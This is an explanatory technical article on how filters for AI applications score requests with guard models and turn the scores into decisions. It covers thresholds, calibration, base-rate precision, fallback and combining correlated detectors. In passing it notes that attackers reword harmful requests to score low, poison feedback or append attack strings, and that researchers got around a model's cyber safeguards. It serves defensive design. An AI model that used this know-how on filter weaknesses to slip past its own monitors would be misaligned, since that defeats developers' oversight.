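# Risk scoring and adaptive decision policies for filtering requests to AI applications

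## How a filter turns a request into a decision

Many AI applications use software called a filter to check each request before a model answers it, and many check the answer too. One or more detectors in the filter process the text and give it a risk score, a number that rises with the estimated risk. The detector is often a guard model, which judges whether a request or response breaks a safety policy. A decision policy then maps the scores, along with facts about the user and the application, to an action, such as allowing or blocking the request.

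The detector estimates a request's risk as a score, and the policy decides what to do with the request, so the same score can lead to different decisions. Cloudflare's *Evaluation example* gives a case from web security, where Cloudflare filters requests to other companies' sites. A request scores 26. If the site's owner has set the threshold (the score at which the decision changes) at 25, the filter challenges the visitor. If the threshold is 40, the filter takes no action.

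### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a user of a coding assistant types, "Help me test our office network for weaknesses." A network administrator would have good reason to ask this, but so would someone with no right to be on the network. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories for the classifiers that guard its Claude Fable 5 model: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, counts as high-risk dual use, while scanning publicly accessible systems counts as low-risk. The user could be asking for either kind of work. According to Anthropic, the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authority, and the request doesn't include either detail.

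The detectors run first, and their results depend heavily on how much text they receive. Databricks, a data-platform company, offers a gateway, software that sits between an application and the models it calls. According to Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, the gateway sends its guard model only the user's latest message, without the earlier conversation or the application's instructions. If the user pasted in a signed testing contract two messages ago, the guard model doesn't receive it. Anthropic's checks on Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Those checks would cover the contract, along with any alarming web page the assistant fetched, even though the user never typed its text.

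A detector then scores the request. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model for developers that returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a guard model that outputs the policy category it detects and derives its confidence from the probability with which it generated that answer. Suppose the network request scores 0.62 for cyber abuse. That score means a 62% chance of harm only if the detector is well calibrated, that is, if about 62 in 100 requests with that score are harmful.

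Suppose the builder's policy allows every request that scores below 0.3 and blocks every request that scores 0.8 or higher. Scores in between form the review band. The filter escalates requests in that band, including the network request at 0.62, by sending them to a model that uses more computing or to a human reviewer before the final decision. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a pair of thresholds like this for Google's models, and the share of requests that fall between them determines how much computing the second classifier adds. A policy can also treat categories differently. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the example of an application that automatically blocks a high-confidence cyber-abuse prompt but sends a lower-confidence request for regulated advice to a larger classifier or a human queue. Other policies ignore the score. Databricks' guard model reports a confidence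 between 0 and 1 with its flag, but any flag blocks the request, however low the confidence.

The policy may also depend on who is asking. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals have fewer requests blocked once Anthropic has checked their identity and work. Anthropic lists authorized penetration testing under the program's Red Team Access tier, which only organizations can join. OpenAI runs a similar program for vetted defenders. A filter can therefore allow the same sentence about the office network from a vetted security firm and block it from a stranger. One user, Helton, reports in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that Anthropic's coding tool blocked a request, and that approval for dual-use work came a few days after Helton registered for the program.

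A filter can do more than allow or refuse a request. Some filters rewrite the text, for instance by masking an email address before the model receives it. Others use fallback, answering a flagged request with a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Fable's classifiers flag an offensive cybersecurity request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 normally answers in the same conversation, with a notice that the model has changed. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company's monitors for GPT-5.3-Codex similarly routed high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2.

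Last, the filter writes a log, and what it records determines what anyone can check afterwards. On Databricks' gateway, usage tracking records a row for every request, including blocked ones, but the table that stores the content of the application's traffic holds only requests that reached the model. If a guardrail blocks a request before it reaches the model, the request's text is stored only in the guard model's own table, and only if the operator turned that table on.

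### Who controls the detector and who controls the policy

Control over these stages is usually split among the model's developer, the application's builder and whoever operates the gateway between them.

With Fable, Anthropic trains the classifiers, sets their boundary and runs them on every request. The builder's part begins after the decision. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal reaches the builder as a normal response that names the policy area, and the builder has to set up any retry on another model. For its strongest cyber models, OpenAI may go beyond the single request and temporarily withdraw access when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. If the builder has given each user an identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may cut off the whole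 organization, so one customer's network testing could leave every other customer without the assistant.

OpenAI's general moderation service leaves the decision to the builder. It supplies a flag and scores while the model answers as usual, and OpenAI notes that the builder must check these results before showing the answer to anyone. OpenAI's *Moderation* recommends using the flag for a first decision and the scores for logging, routing or human review.

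A gateway operator can override some of this without changing the application. API7's *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails* describes a gateway that acts on OpenAI's own flag by default but lets the operator set a separate threshold for each category instead. The operator may also have to choose what happens to every request when the detector is down and there are no scores to act on. Databricks' gateway blocks requests in that case. NeuralTrust's gateway forwards requests unchecked when an outside detector such as OpenAI's is unreachable, and records that it did so. It does the same when its own detector is down, unless the operator sets it to block.

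### Why most flags can be wrong

A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful requests that it lets through. A reviewer can't tell from either rate how likely a flagged request is to be harmful. That likelihood is the filter's precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful. Precision depends on both error rates and on the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, which is a property of the traffic rather than the detector.

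Take an application with 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 harmless ones. Suppose the filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It then flags 950 harmful requests and misses 50. It also flags 9,999 harmless ones. Of the 10,949 flags, 950 are correct, which is 8.7%. As a formula, with base rate b, false negative rate m and false positive rate f:

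precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Changing one quantity at a time shows which of them matters.

| Case | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| The filter catches every harmful request | 1,000 | 9,999 | 9.1% |
| The false positive rate falls to 0.01% | 950 | 1,000 | 48.7% |
| The base rate rises to 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 9,990 | 48.7% |

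Perfect detection barely moves the result. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth lifts it more than fivefold.

This is an old point in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that flagged all 20 of those records would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson believed that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore the alarms, which is plausible, but he did not measure it.

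*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an Anthropic filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The filter ran in shadow deployment, which means it processed live traffic and its decisions were recorded but not enforced. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, against 0.38% for an earlier system. Both figures include correct flags as well as false ones. At 0.05%, the 10 million daily requests in the example would produce 5,000 flags. Only 1,000 of those requests are harmful, so at least 4,000 of the flags, or four in five, would still be wrong.

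A filter with low precision can still be useful. In the worked example, the filter flags only 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, so most users would never notice it. But the false flags will probably be concentrated on people whose honest work resembles an attack, such as the network administrator. Anthropic deliberately accepts this for Fable 5, blocking a large fraction of low-risk security requests as a "safety margin" to miss fewer dangerous ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

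The number of flags also limits how much people can review by hand. At two minutes a flag, 10,949 flags would take 365 hours of review a day, or about 46 people on eight-hour shifts. This is one reason to put a second detector before the human reviewers. About 1 in 11 flagged requests is harmful, compared with 1 in 10,000 of all requests, so the second detector starts from a much higher base rate. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would pass on about 902 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones. Real detectors tend to make mistakes on the same requests, so the true gain is smaller. The first detector can still flag liberally, because the second checks its flags. In one two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues built, about 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier, a rate that would be intolerable if every flag meant a refusal.

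Precision also matters when the filter learns from its own flags. In the worked example, an operator who treated every flag as confirmed harm would train the filter on labels that are wrong nine times in ten. Random checks of the almost 10 million allowed requests would hardly ever find the 50 harmful ones the filter missed, since they make up about 1 in 200,000.

### Where the design came from

Scoring and thresholds are much older than AI assistants. Spam filters score each email on its wording and sender, and move it to the junk folder if the score exceeds a threshold. Payment-fraud systems score a card transaction before the bank approves it, and the bank may accept it, decline it or ask the cardholder to confirm. A large part of all email is spam, while nearly all card payments are legitimate, so the base rate in fraud detection is closer to that of the example above. Operators of both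 systems also learn from later events, such as a user moving a message out of the junk folder or a cardholder disputing a charge.

Web application firewalls, which inspect requests to a website, are the simplest example of this design. The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a widely used collection of rules for them, and its *Anomaly Scoring* describes how the rules add up points. A match with a critical rule adds 5 points, an error 4, a warning 3 and a notice 2. The individual rules don't block anything. After all the request rules have run, the firewall denies the request if the total reaches a threshold, which is 5 by default. One weakness of this method is that the total partly depends on how many rules cover an attack. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection (smuggling database commands into a web form), so such an attack easily collects 15 or 20 points, while a rare protocol attack may match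 a single rule and collect 5. The CRS project therefore warns against thresholds above the default and criticizes Cloudflare by name for setting them higher. A higher threshold blocks fewer harmless visitors, but it also lets through attacks that only one rule can detect.

### Fixed and adaptive policies

A fixed policy takes the same action for the same scores and context until somebody rewrites it. An adaptive policy changes in response to what the filter encounters after deployment. A rule that lets verified security firms through and blocks strangers takes context into account, but it is still fixed if the rule itself doesn't change. Using more computation on suspicious requests doesn't make a policy adaptive in this sense either, although Cunningham and colleagues call their two-stage design a form of "adaptive computation".

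The simplest part to adapt is the threshold. CRS describes a common practice in which operators start with a threshold as high as 10,000, which blocks almost nothing, and gradually lower it as they remove false positives. But if the administrator and the intruder both score 0.62, no threshold can separate them. Operators can also change the weights, which set how much each detector or rule contributes to the total. In CRS, the weights are the points per severity level, and operators rarely change them. The rules can change too, whether they are firewall patterns or a guard model's written instructions. Databricks advises its customers to review logged decisions and refine the guard model's prompt. The most fundamental change is to retrain the classifier, which may then give the administrator and the intruder different scores.

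In the summer of 2026, Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity filtering and loosened its biology filtering. Amazon researchers had found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In August, the complaint was that the biology classifier had blocked almost everything in its field. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff rewrote the classifier's rules to allow benign uses, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained it. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The company doesn't give a figure for how often the retrained classifier catches harmful and dual-use research content,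 saying only that it still "generally" triggers on such content.

Both updates took weeks, and people decided what the classifier should learn. A system can also adapt without a person making that decision, by moving its threshold or retraining on each day's reports and appeals. It then corrects its mistakes faster, but anyone who can supply feedback gains some influence over the filter, including attackers who deliberately supply false feedback (poisoning).

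## What a risk score measures

The network administrator's score of 0.62 can be a probability of harm only if the detector estimates one, and many detectors estimate something else.

### Four kinds of score

A risk score may estimate the probability that a request breaks the policy, or the severity of the harm if somebody acted on the answer. Some detectors instead report confidence in their verdict, whether or not they flagged the request. Others measure how closely the text resembles examples the operator already knows to be bad.

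Take two requests. One user asks for an insulting poem about a named colleague, which almost certainly breaks a rule against harassment but would do little damage. Another asks how to grow a certain bacterium. That is almost certainly homework, with a small chance that the user is planning mass murder. With invented numbers, the four kinds of score might look like this:

| Kind of score | Insulting poem | Bacterium question |
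|---|---|---|
| Probability of a breach | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Severity, out of 100 | 15 | 98 |
| Confidence in the verdict | 0.95 ("unsafe") | 0.99 ("safe") |
| Similarity to known bad examples | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The poem scores higher on probability and similarity, while the bacterium question scores higher on severity. The bacterium question also scores slightly higher on confidence, but its verdict is "safe", so a policy that used the confidence without the verdict would block the wrong request.

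Multiplying probability by severity is a sound way to compare the two requests only if the severity numbers are proportional to the amount of harm. On the 100-point scale, the poem scores 14.25 and the bacterium question 0.98. But if a biological attack would do a million times as much damage as the poem, the order reverses. Counting the poem's harm as 1, the poem scores 0.95 and the bacterium question 10,000. A scale that stops at 100 cannot represent that difference, so a policy needs separate rules for catastrophic categories.

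Commercial scales differ in the same way. In undated documentation, WhyLabs describes a score from 1 to 100 for how likely an exchange is to be risky, where 1 means "quite certain" that it is safe and 100 means "quite certain" that it is high-risk. The customer can pick low, medium or high sensitivity, and the company sets the threshold for each. Databricks' guard model reports a confidence, the OWASP Core Rule Set adds up severity points, and OpenAI's moderation service gives a separate score for each category of harm. A threshold of 60 or 0.6 chosen for one product therefore can't be reused in another.

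### How a guard model's answer becomes a number

Most guard models are language models that answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before writing a word, the model computes a number called a logit for every word it could write next. Software takes the logits of the two possible answers, z_unsafe and z_safe, and converts them:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

The result depends only on the gap between the two logits. If they are equal, the result is 0.5. If the logit for "unsafe" is higher by 2, it is 0.88, and if higher by 4, it is 0.98. The formula ignores every other word, so the result looks normal even when the model was about to write a different word.

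This calculation does not tie the result to how often such requests are harmful. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, gave guard models a prompt consisting of a single space. Llama Guard 2 assigned "safe" a probability of 98.9% and one version of Aegis-Guard assigned it 29.4%, so their scores differed widely even with no text to assess.

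The score can also depend on text that the model isn't supposed to judge. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired the same safe response with a safe prompt and then an unsafe one, and asked guard models to classify the response. The unsafe prompt raised Qwen3Guard's average probability of "unsafe" by 0.39. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses, gave nearly the same scores in both cases. Guard models' scores also vary between paraphrases, and smaller models are less consistent than larger ones (*Guarding the Meaning*, 2025).

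This kind of score is nearly useless for guard models that write out their reasoning before the verdict, because the reasoning has usually settled the verdict by the time the model gives it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested one such model and found 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so an operator who wants to flag slightly fewer requests has almost no intermediate scores to work with. When the test allowed only 1% false positives, the model kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it catches.

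### Calibration and its repair

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were correct:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a detector gives 800 verdicts at 60% confidence, of which 60% are right, and 200 at 95% confidence, of which 80% are right. The error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15, or only 3%, even though the detector's most confident verdicts are wrong 20% of the time, four times the 5% implied by their confidence.

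A detector with low calibration error can still be useless. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that gives every request a score of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

On public benchmarks, guard models are often poorly calibrated, mostly because they are too confident. Among the nine models that Liu and colleagues tested, WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error for judging prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for judging responses, at 11.4%. WildGuard still classified well on prompts that attackers had altered to get past safeguards, but its calibration error on them was 34.9%.

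Newer models still have this problem. Lek and colleagues compared 13 guard models on seven benchmarks and found average errors from 8.75%, for their own model, LLaDA-Guard, to 25.8%. Qwen3Guard 8B, the best of the 13 at ranking unsafe items above safe ones, had an error of 13.8%.

These averages combine datasets with very different errors. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested the smallest Qwen3Guard model. Its error was 8.5% on one moderation dataset, 27.7% on another, and 47.4% on a set of prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override an application's instructions. On the prompt injection set, a random harmful item still scored higher than a random harmless one about 97% of the time. The model's scores ranked those items almost correctly but were unusable as probabilities.

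Services sold on their calibration had the same problem. Typesafe AI claims that its decision model Jev gives well-calibrated probabilities. Messoudi and Mansar measured a calibration error of 3.4% on the first moderation dataset but about 18% on the second and on the prompt injections. The error of OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, used through an interface built for such decisions, ranged from 10% to 30% across four moderation and safety datasets. Messoudi and Mansar also fitted a plain logistic regression to 2,000 labeled examples from each dataset. On all three datasets where both it and the guard model ran, its errors were lower, between 3.7% and 8.7%, and it ranked items about as well. Labels from the operator's own traffic may therefore matter more for calibration than the choice of guard model.

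An operator with such labels can also repair an existing score. Temperature scaling divides both logits by a number T, chosen to make the probabilities fit the labeled examples as well as possible. With T = 2, a gap of 4 becomes a gap of 2 and the score falls from 0.98 to 0.88. The order of the requests stays the same, and a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so temperature can correct overconfidence but can't correct a lean toward one verdict. Platt scaling can do both, because it fits two numbers to a detector's raw score s:

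p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

The number a stretches or compresses the scores, and b shifts them all toward "safe" or "unsafe".

How well temperature scaling works depends on where the labels come from. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a single temperature cut the calibration error of ResponseGuard, a model that gives its verdict without written reasoning, from 4.3% to 1.5%. Liu and colleagues set the temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to the others, as an operator without local labels might. For response classification, average calibration error fell by at most 3.3 percentage points in eight of the nine models and rose from 11.4% to 14.5% in the ninth, MD-Judge.

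### Correcting for the base rate

Even a perfectly calibrated score is calibrated only for a particular mix of requests. Test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of harmful items than real traffic does. In Messoudi and Mansar's moderation and safety sets, between 44% and 67% of the items were harmful.

Suppose a detector is well calibrated on a test set that is half harmful. Among test items that score 0.9, the odds of harm are 9 to 1. Since harmful and harmless items are equally common in the test set, a score of 0.9 must be nine times as common among harmful items as among harmless ones. In an application where 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the odds of harm before seeing the score are 1 to 9,999. A score of 0.9 multiplies those odds by nine, giving 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.0009.

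In general, with base rate b in the test set and b′ in the application:

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]

| Score, calibrated on a half-harmful test set | Probability of harm at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0098 |
| 0.999 | 0.091 |
| 0.9999 | 0.5 |

The filter in the earlier worked example had a precision of 8.7% at this base rate because it flagged harmful requests at 950 times the rate of harmless ones. A flag from that filter is far stronger evidence than a score of 0.9, and corresponds to a score of about 0.999 on a balanced test set.

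The scores that matter in deployment are at the very top of the scale, where tests provide the least evidence. To check that a score of 0.9999 is right, a tester would need tens of thousands of items with roughly that score, enough to find the few that are harmless. Messoudi and Mansar's moderation and safety test sets each have between 250 and 1,050 items across all scores.

LLaDA-Guard's scoring method makes the assumption about the base rate explicit. The model estimates the probability of the text if it were unsafe and if it were safe, and the score is the logarithm of the first minus the logarithm of the second. Lek and colleagues treat any score above zero as unsafe, which makes sense if harmful and harmless texts are equally common. If 1 in 10,000 texts were harmful, the score would have to exceed 9.2 before a text was more likely to be harmful than harmless. Lek and colleagues point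 out that operators often don't know the true ratio.

The correction assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless requests change, and that each kind looks the same in the application as in the test. This assumption is doubtful. Many benchmarks fill their harmless half with prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as questions about killing mosquitoes. Ordinary users send fewer of these, so a high-scoring request in real traffic may be more likely to be harmful than the table suggests. Attackers have the opposite effect when they reword harmful requests until they score low. The corrected figure is a better starting point than the raw 0.9, but the operator still has to check it against labeled traffic.

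Correcting for the base rate doesn't change how the requests rank, so an operator who sets the threshold by counting flags and errors in real traffic can skip it. The correction matters when a policy uses the score as a probability, for instance to compare the expected harm of allowing a request with the harm of blocking it.

### Severity and strictness

Two operators can agree on how dangerous a request is and still disagree about allowing it. A forum for adults may accept sexual content that a homework helper has to block. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlexBench, a benchmark that tests whether guard models can cope with such differences. It has 4,000 test items, half prompts and half prompts with responses, and each has one of five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. Under the strict policy, only benign items count as safe. The moderate policy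 also accepts the low tier, and the loose policy adds the moderate tier.

Ding and colleagues reset each open model's threshold for each policy, using separate validation examples, and reported F1, which combines precision and recall. On prompts, Qwen3Guard 8B scored 83.0 under the strict policy and 67.1 under the loose one. The researchers conclude that models trained on a fixed line between safe and unsafe don't adapt well when the line moves, even with a new threshold. That fits their training, which rewards separating safe items from unsafe ones but not scoring an extreme request above a moderate one with the same label.

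The size of the drop is less informative than it looks, because F1 usually falls when unsafe items become rarer, and half of the items are unsafe under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one. A detector that caught 85% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 20% of safe ones under both policies would score 82.9 under the strict policy and 69.4 under the loose one. The change in mix can't explain all the results, though, because on responses Qwen3Guard's F1 was lower under the strict policy than under the loose one.

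Resetting the threshold also seems to have failed in some cases. WildGuard scored 54.55 on responses under the moderate policy, exactly what a detector would score by flagging every response, since 37.5% of them are unsafe under that policy. With its ordinary verdicts and no reset, it scored 77.54.

Ding and colleagues propose FlexGuard as a remedy, a guard model that gives a category and a severity score from 0 to 100. To train it, they had a larger language model score existing examples against a written rubric. They then moved the scores of items labeled safe into the range 0 to 40 and those of items labeled unsafe into the range 40 to 100, so a raw score of 70 became 28 for a safe item and 82 for an unsafe one. They call this step "calibration", but it only makes the scores agree with the labels, and a FlexGuard score of 82 is not a probability of 82%. In a second stage of training, the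 model received a higher reward the closer its score was to the target.

An operator can use the rubric's boundaries as thresholds (20 for strict, 40 for moderate, 60 for loose) or set the threshold on a small labeled sample. With the second method, FlexGuard averaged 81.8 on prompts across the three policies, against 77.3 for the best competitor, Doubao-1.8. On responses it averaged 80.3, against 77.4 for GPT-5 in the paper's results table. That is a gain of 3.7%, not the 9.64% stated in the paper's text. Qwen3Guard's built-in loose mode scored 77.8 on responses, slightly better than GPT-5, without any threshold reset.

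The best evidence for severity scores comes from a comparison Ding and colleagues made within their project. A model trained only on safe and unsafe labels averaged 64.3 on prompts, while the same kind of model trained on the adjusted severity scores averaged 77.9, even before the second stage.

FlexBench favors FlexGuard because the same rubric guided the labeling of the benchmark and the scoring of FlexGuard's training data. A language model also proposed the benchmark's labels before people checked them. On older public benchmarks, which use a single cutoff between safe and unsafe, FlexGuard averaged 84.0 on prompts, slightly behind BingoGuard's 84.4. All the tests were in English.

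The rubric also mixes the probability of harm into its severity score. It adds points for clear intent and subtracts them for vague wording, so a vague request about a terrible weapon can score below an explicit request for something less harmful. An operator who then multiplied the score by a separate probability would count the same uncertainty twice.

### Scores that are missing or invalid

A policy sometimes receives a number that doesn't measure risk. On WhyLabs' scale, 0 means the software didn't compute a score, while 1 means the exchange is almost certainly safe. A policy that blocks everything above a threshold would treat the two alike and let an unchecked request through.

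Reasoning models can fail in a similar way because they use some of their limited tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on hidden reasoning before they answer. Leong (2026) had three older reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate 100 prompts for risk and reply with only a number, as reported in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of them returned a valid score, because the hidden reasoning used all the tokens and left the replies empty. With 500 tokens, o3 and o4-mini scored every prompt, Gemini scored 99, and all three separated harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly.

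When a model returns an empty reply, the software that reads it determines the score. Leong's program turned empty replies into 1.0, the highest risk. As a result, 12 of 31 models in an early screening seemed to rate every prompt as maximally dangerous, and Leong at first suspected that their training was the cause. If a program filled in 0 instead, it would allow every harmful request without showing the operator an error message.

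A token limit that works when tested on ordinary requests may still fail on harmful ones. With a limit of 46 tokens, half of o3's replies to simple harmless prompts were valid. Harmful prompts with an attack string attached needed a limit of 117 tokens to reach the same rate. At a limit of 80, Leong's fitted curve implies valid scores for more than 99% of the harmless prompts, but only 13% of the replies to the harmful ones were valid. The harmful prompts also differed in length, so harmfulness may not be why they needed more tokens. Leong measured these curves only on o3.

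Allowing a model more tokens doesn't always produce a valid score. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gave no valid score for any of ten harmful prompts, even with at least 200 tokens. For another reply, the stored score was 1,945 on a scale that ends at 1, which Leong attributes to a parsing error. Software that reads scores should reject values outside the scale and record missing scores as missing, so that the decision policy can handle them separately from low scores.

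## Combining several scores into one

Suppose three detectors score the network administrator's request. A guard model gives it 0.62 for cyber abuse, a search for similar known attacks gives 0.85, and a prompt-injection detector gives 0.05. The example policy allows requests below 0.3 and blocks those at 0.8 or higher. The policy blocks this request if it uses the highest score, but sends the request to review if it uses the average, 0.51.

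### Five rules

The simplest rule blocks a request if any detector flags it. This suits detectors that each cover a different kind of harm, but it assumes that each is reliable enough to block requests on its own. False positives also add up. If five detectors each flag 0.5% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they flag 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%. With 10 million harmless requests a day, nearly 250,000 would be wrongly blocked, compared with 50,000 for one detector.

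A real stack can do worse than such a calculation predicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around a language model and set the thresholds of four to block only 1% of a collection of general instructions. The whole stack refused 83% of the harmless prompts in a test, while an estimate based on the separate safeguards had predicted 60%. One reason such estimates can fail is that some safeguards alter the prompt before later ones receive it.

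Comparing the maximum score with one threshold blocks the same requests as the first rule, if every detector uses that threshold. Unlike the first rule, it also keeps a combined score, which the policy can use for a review band. But taking the maximum assumes that all the scores are on the same scale. A similarity of 0.85 isn't a probability of 0.85, and the most overconfident detector will often set the maximum. Adding a detector can raise the combined score but never lower it.

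A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. This assumes that a high score from one detector and a low score from another can offset each other at a fixed rate. If the weights add up to 1, the sum is an average, and low scores from most detectors can hide a high score from a specialized one. Suppose one of five equally weighted detectors gives a request 0.98 because it recognizes a rare attack, and the other four give it 0.10. The average is 0.28, so the policy allows the request. Agreement among detectors doesn't raise the combined score either, since five scores of 0.7 average 0.7.

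A learned combiner is a small model that takes the detectors' scores as inputs and learns from labeled requests how to weigh them. It can give little weight to a detector that duplicates another, or learn that a high similarity score matters only when the guard model's score is also high. Its accuracy depends on correct labels and on future traffic resembling the training data. If all the attacks in that data share some accidental feature, such as their length, the combiner may learn to detect that feature instead of harm.

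The last rule adds log-likelihood ratios. A signal's likelihood ratio is its frequency among harmful requests divided by its frequency among harmless ones. The base-rate correction multiplied the odds of harm by one such ratio, and an operator can repeat the step for each further signal:

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + log(LR₁) + log(LR₂) + …

This rule takes the base rate into account, and signals that are more common among harmless requests lower the total. It gives the right answer if the operator knows the ratios and the signals are independent, both among harmful requests and among harmless ones. If the signals aren't independent, the rule counts the same evidence more than once.

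### When detectors make the same mistakes

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful and that two signals each multiply the odds of harm by 100. If the signals are independent, together they raise the odds from 1:9,999 to 10,000:9,999, a probability of about 50%. If the second signal only repeats the first, it adds no evidence, and the odds rise only to 100:9,999, a probability of about 1%.

Most pairs of detectors fall in between. Suppose each detector flags 90% of harmful requests and 0.9% of harmless ones, so one flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 100. Suppose also that the second detector flags 90% of the harmful requests the first flagged. How much the second flag raises the odds then depends on how many of the first detector's false positives the second repeats.

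| Share of false positives repeated | The second flag multiplies the odds by | Probability of harm after both flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (independent) | 100 | 50% |
| 10% | 9 | 8% |
| 30% | 3 | 3% |
| 90% | 1 | 1% |

Repeating just one false positive in ten removes most of the benefit.

Detectors can also miss the same harmful requests. For two detectors that judge the same inputs, with false negative rates m₁ and m₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relation:

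P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both detectors miss exactly the same requests.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap in filters that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before they run. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 test actions that a filter should block. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of these actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. The formula gives a ρ of about 0.43. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed more on its own, 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

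A correlation of that size is even more harmful to a rule that blocks only when two detectors agree. If each has a false positive rate of 0.5% and their mistakes are independent, both flag 0.0025% of harmless requests, or about 250 a day in the earlier example. With a correlation of 0.43, both flag 0.22%, or more than 21,000 a day.

A detector's accuracy when measured alone is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to a combination. Yang found that an extra pack of rules cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting escalations to a human as misses, but the pack caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. Yang's test had no attacker who adapted to the filters, and it included material that the rules' developers had used to tune them. On an outside set of actions, the rules missed 52.9%.

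Language models seem especially likely to repeat each other's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their errors are correlated, more strongly among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. An operator who replaces two mediocre guard models with two excellent ones may therefore gain less than expected from the models' individual performance. Detectors of different kinds may share fewer errors. Anthropic, for example, pairs a classifier with a probe that reads the model's internal activations.

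*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a Gaussian copula to estimate how often a larger group of detectors will fail together. This statistical model separates each detector's error rate from the dependence between the detectors' errors, so the operator can change one detector's error rate without changing the assumed dependence. In the simplest form of the model, each detector's tendency to err combines a common factor, such as the difficulty of the request, with noise specific to that detector.

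It is hard to tell whether overlap comes from the detectors or from the requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each of their seven safeguards separately and recorded which of 100 harmful requests succeeded. No two safeguards' results were measurably more alike than those of two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model, which had a correlation of 0.62. Some requests may be easier for an attacker to get answered, whatever the safeguard. In Yang's data, difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on the method. If difficulty is the main cause, replacing one detector with another of similar accuracy won't help much.

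### Two published designs

*Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) combines three detectors in a weighted sum. The system translates each request into English, then runs a trained classifier, a search for similar known prompts, and a general language model that compares how well the labels "harmful" and "safe" fit the text. It blocks the request if the sum reaches a threshold. If the detectors disagree, or the sum is close to the threshold, it refers the request to a human reviewer.

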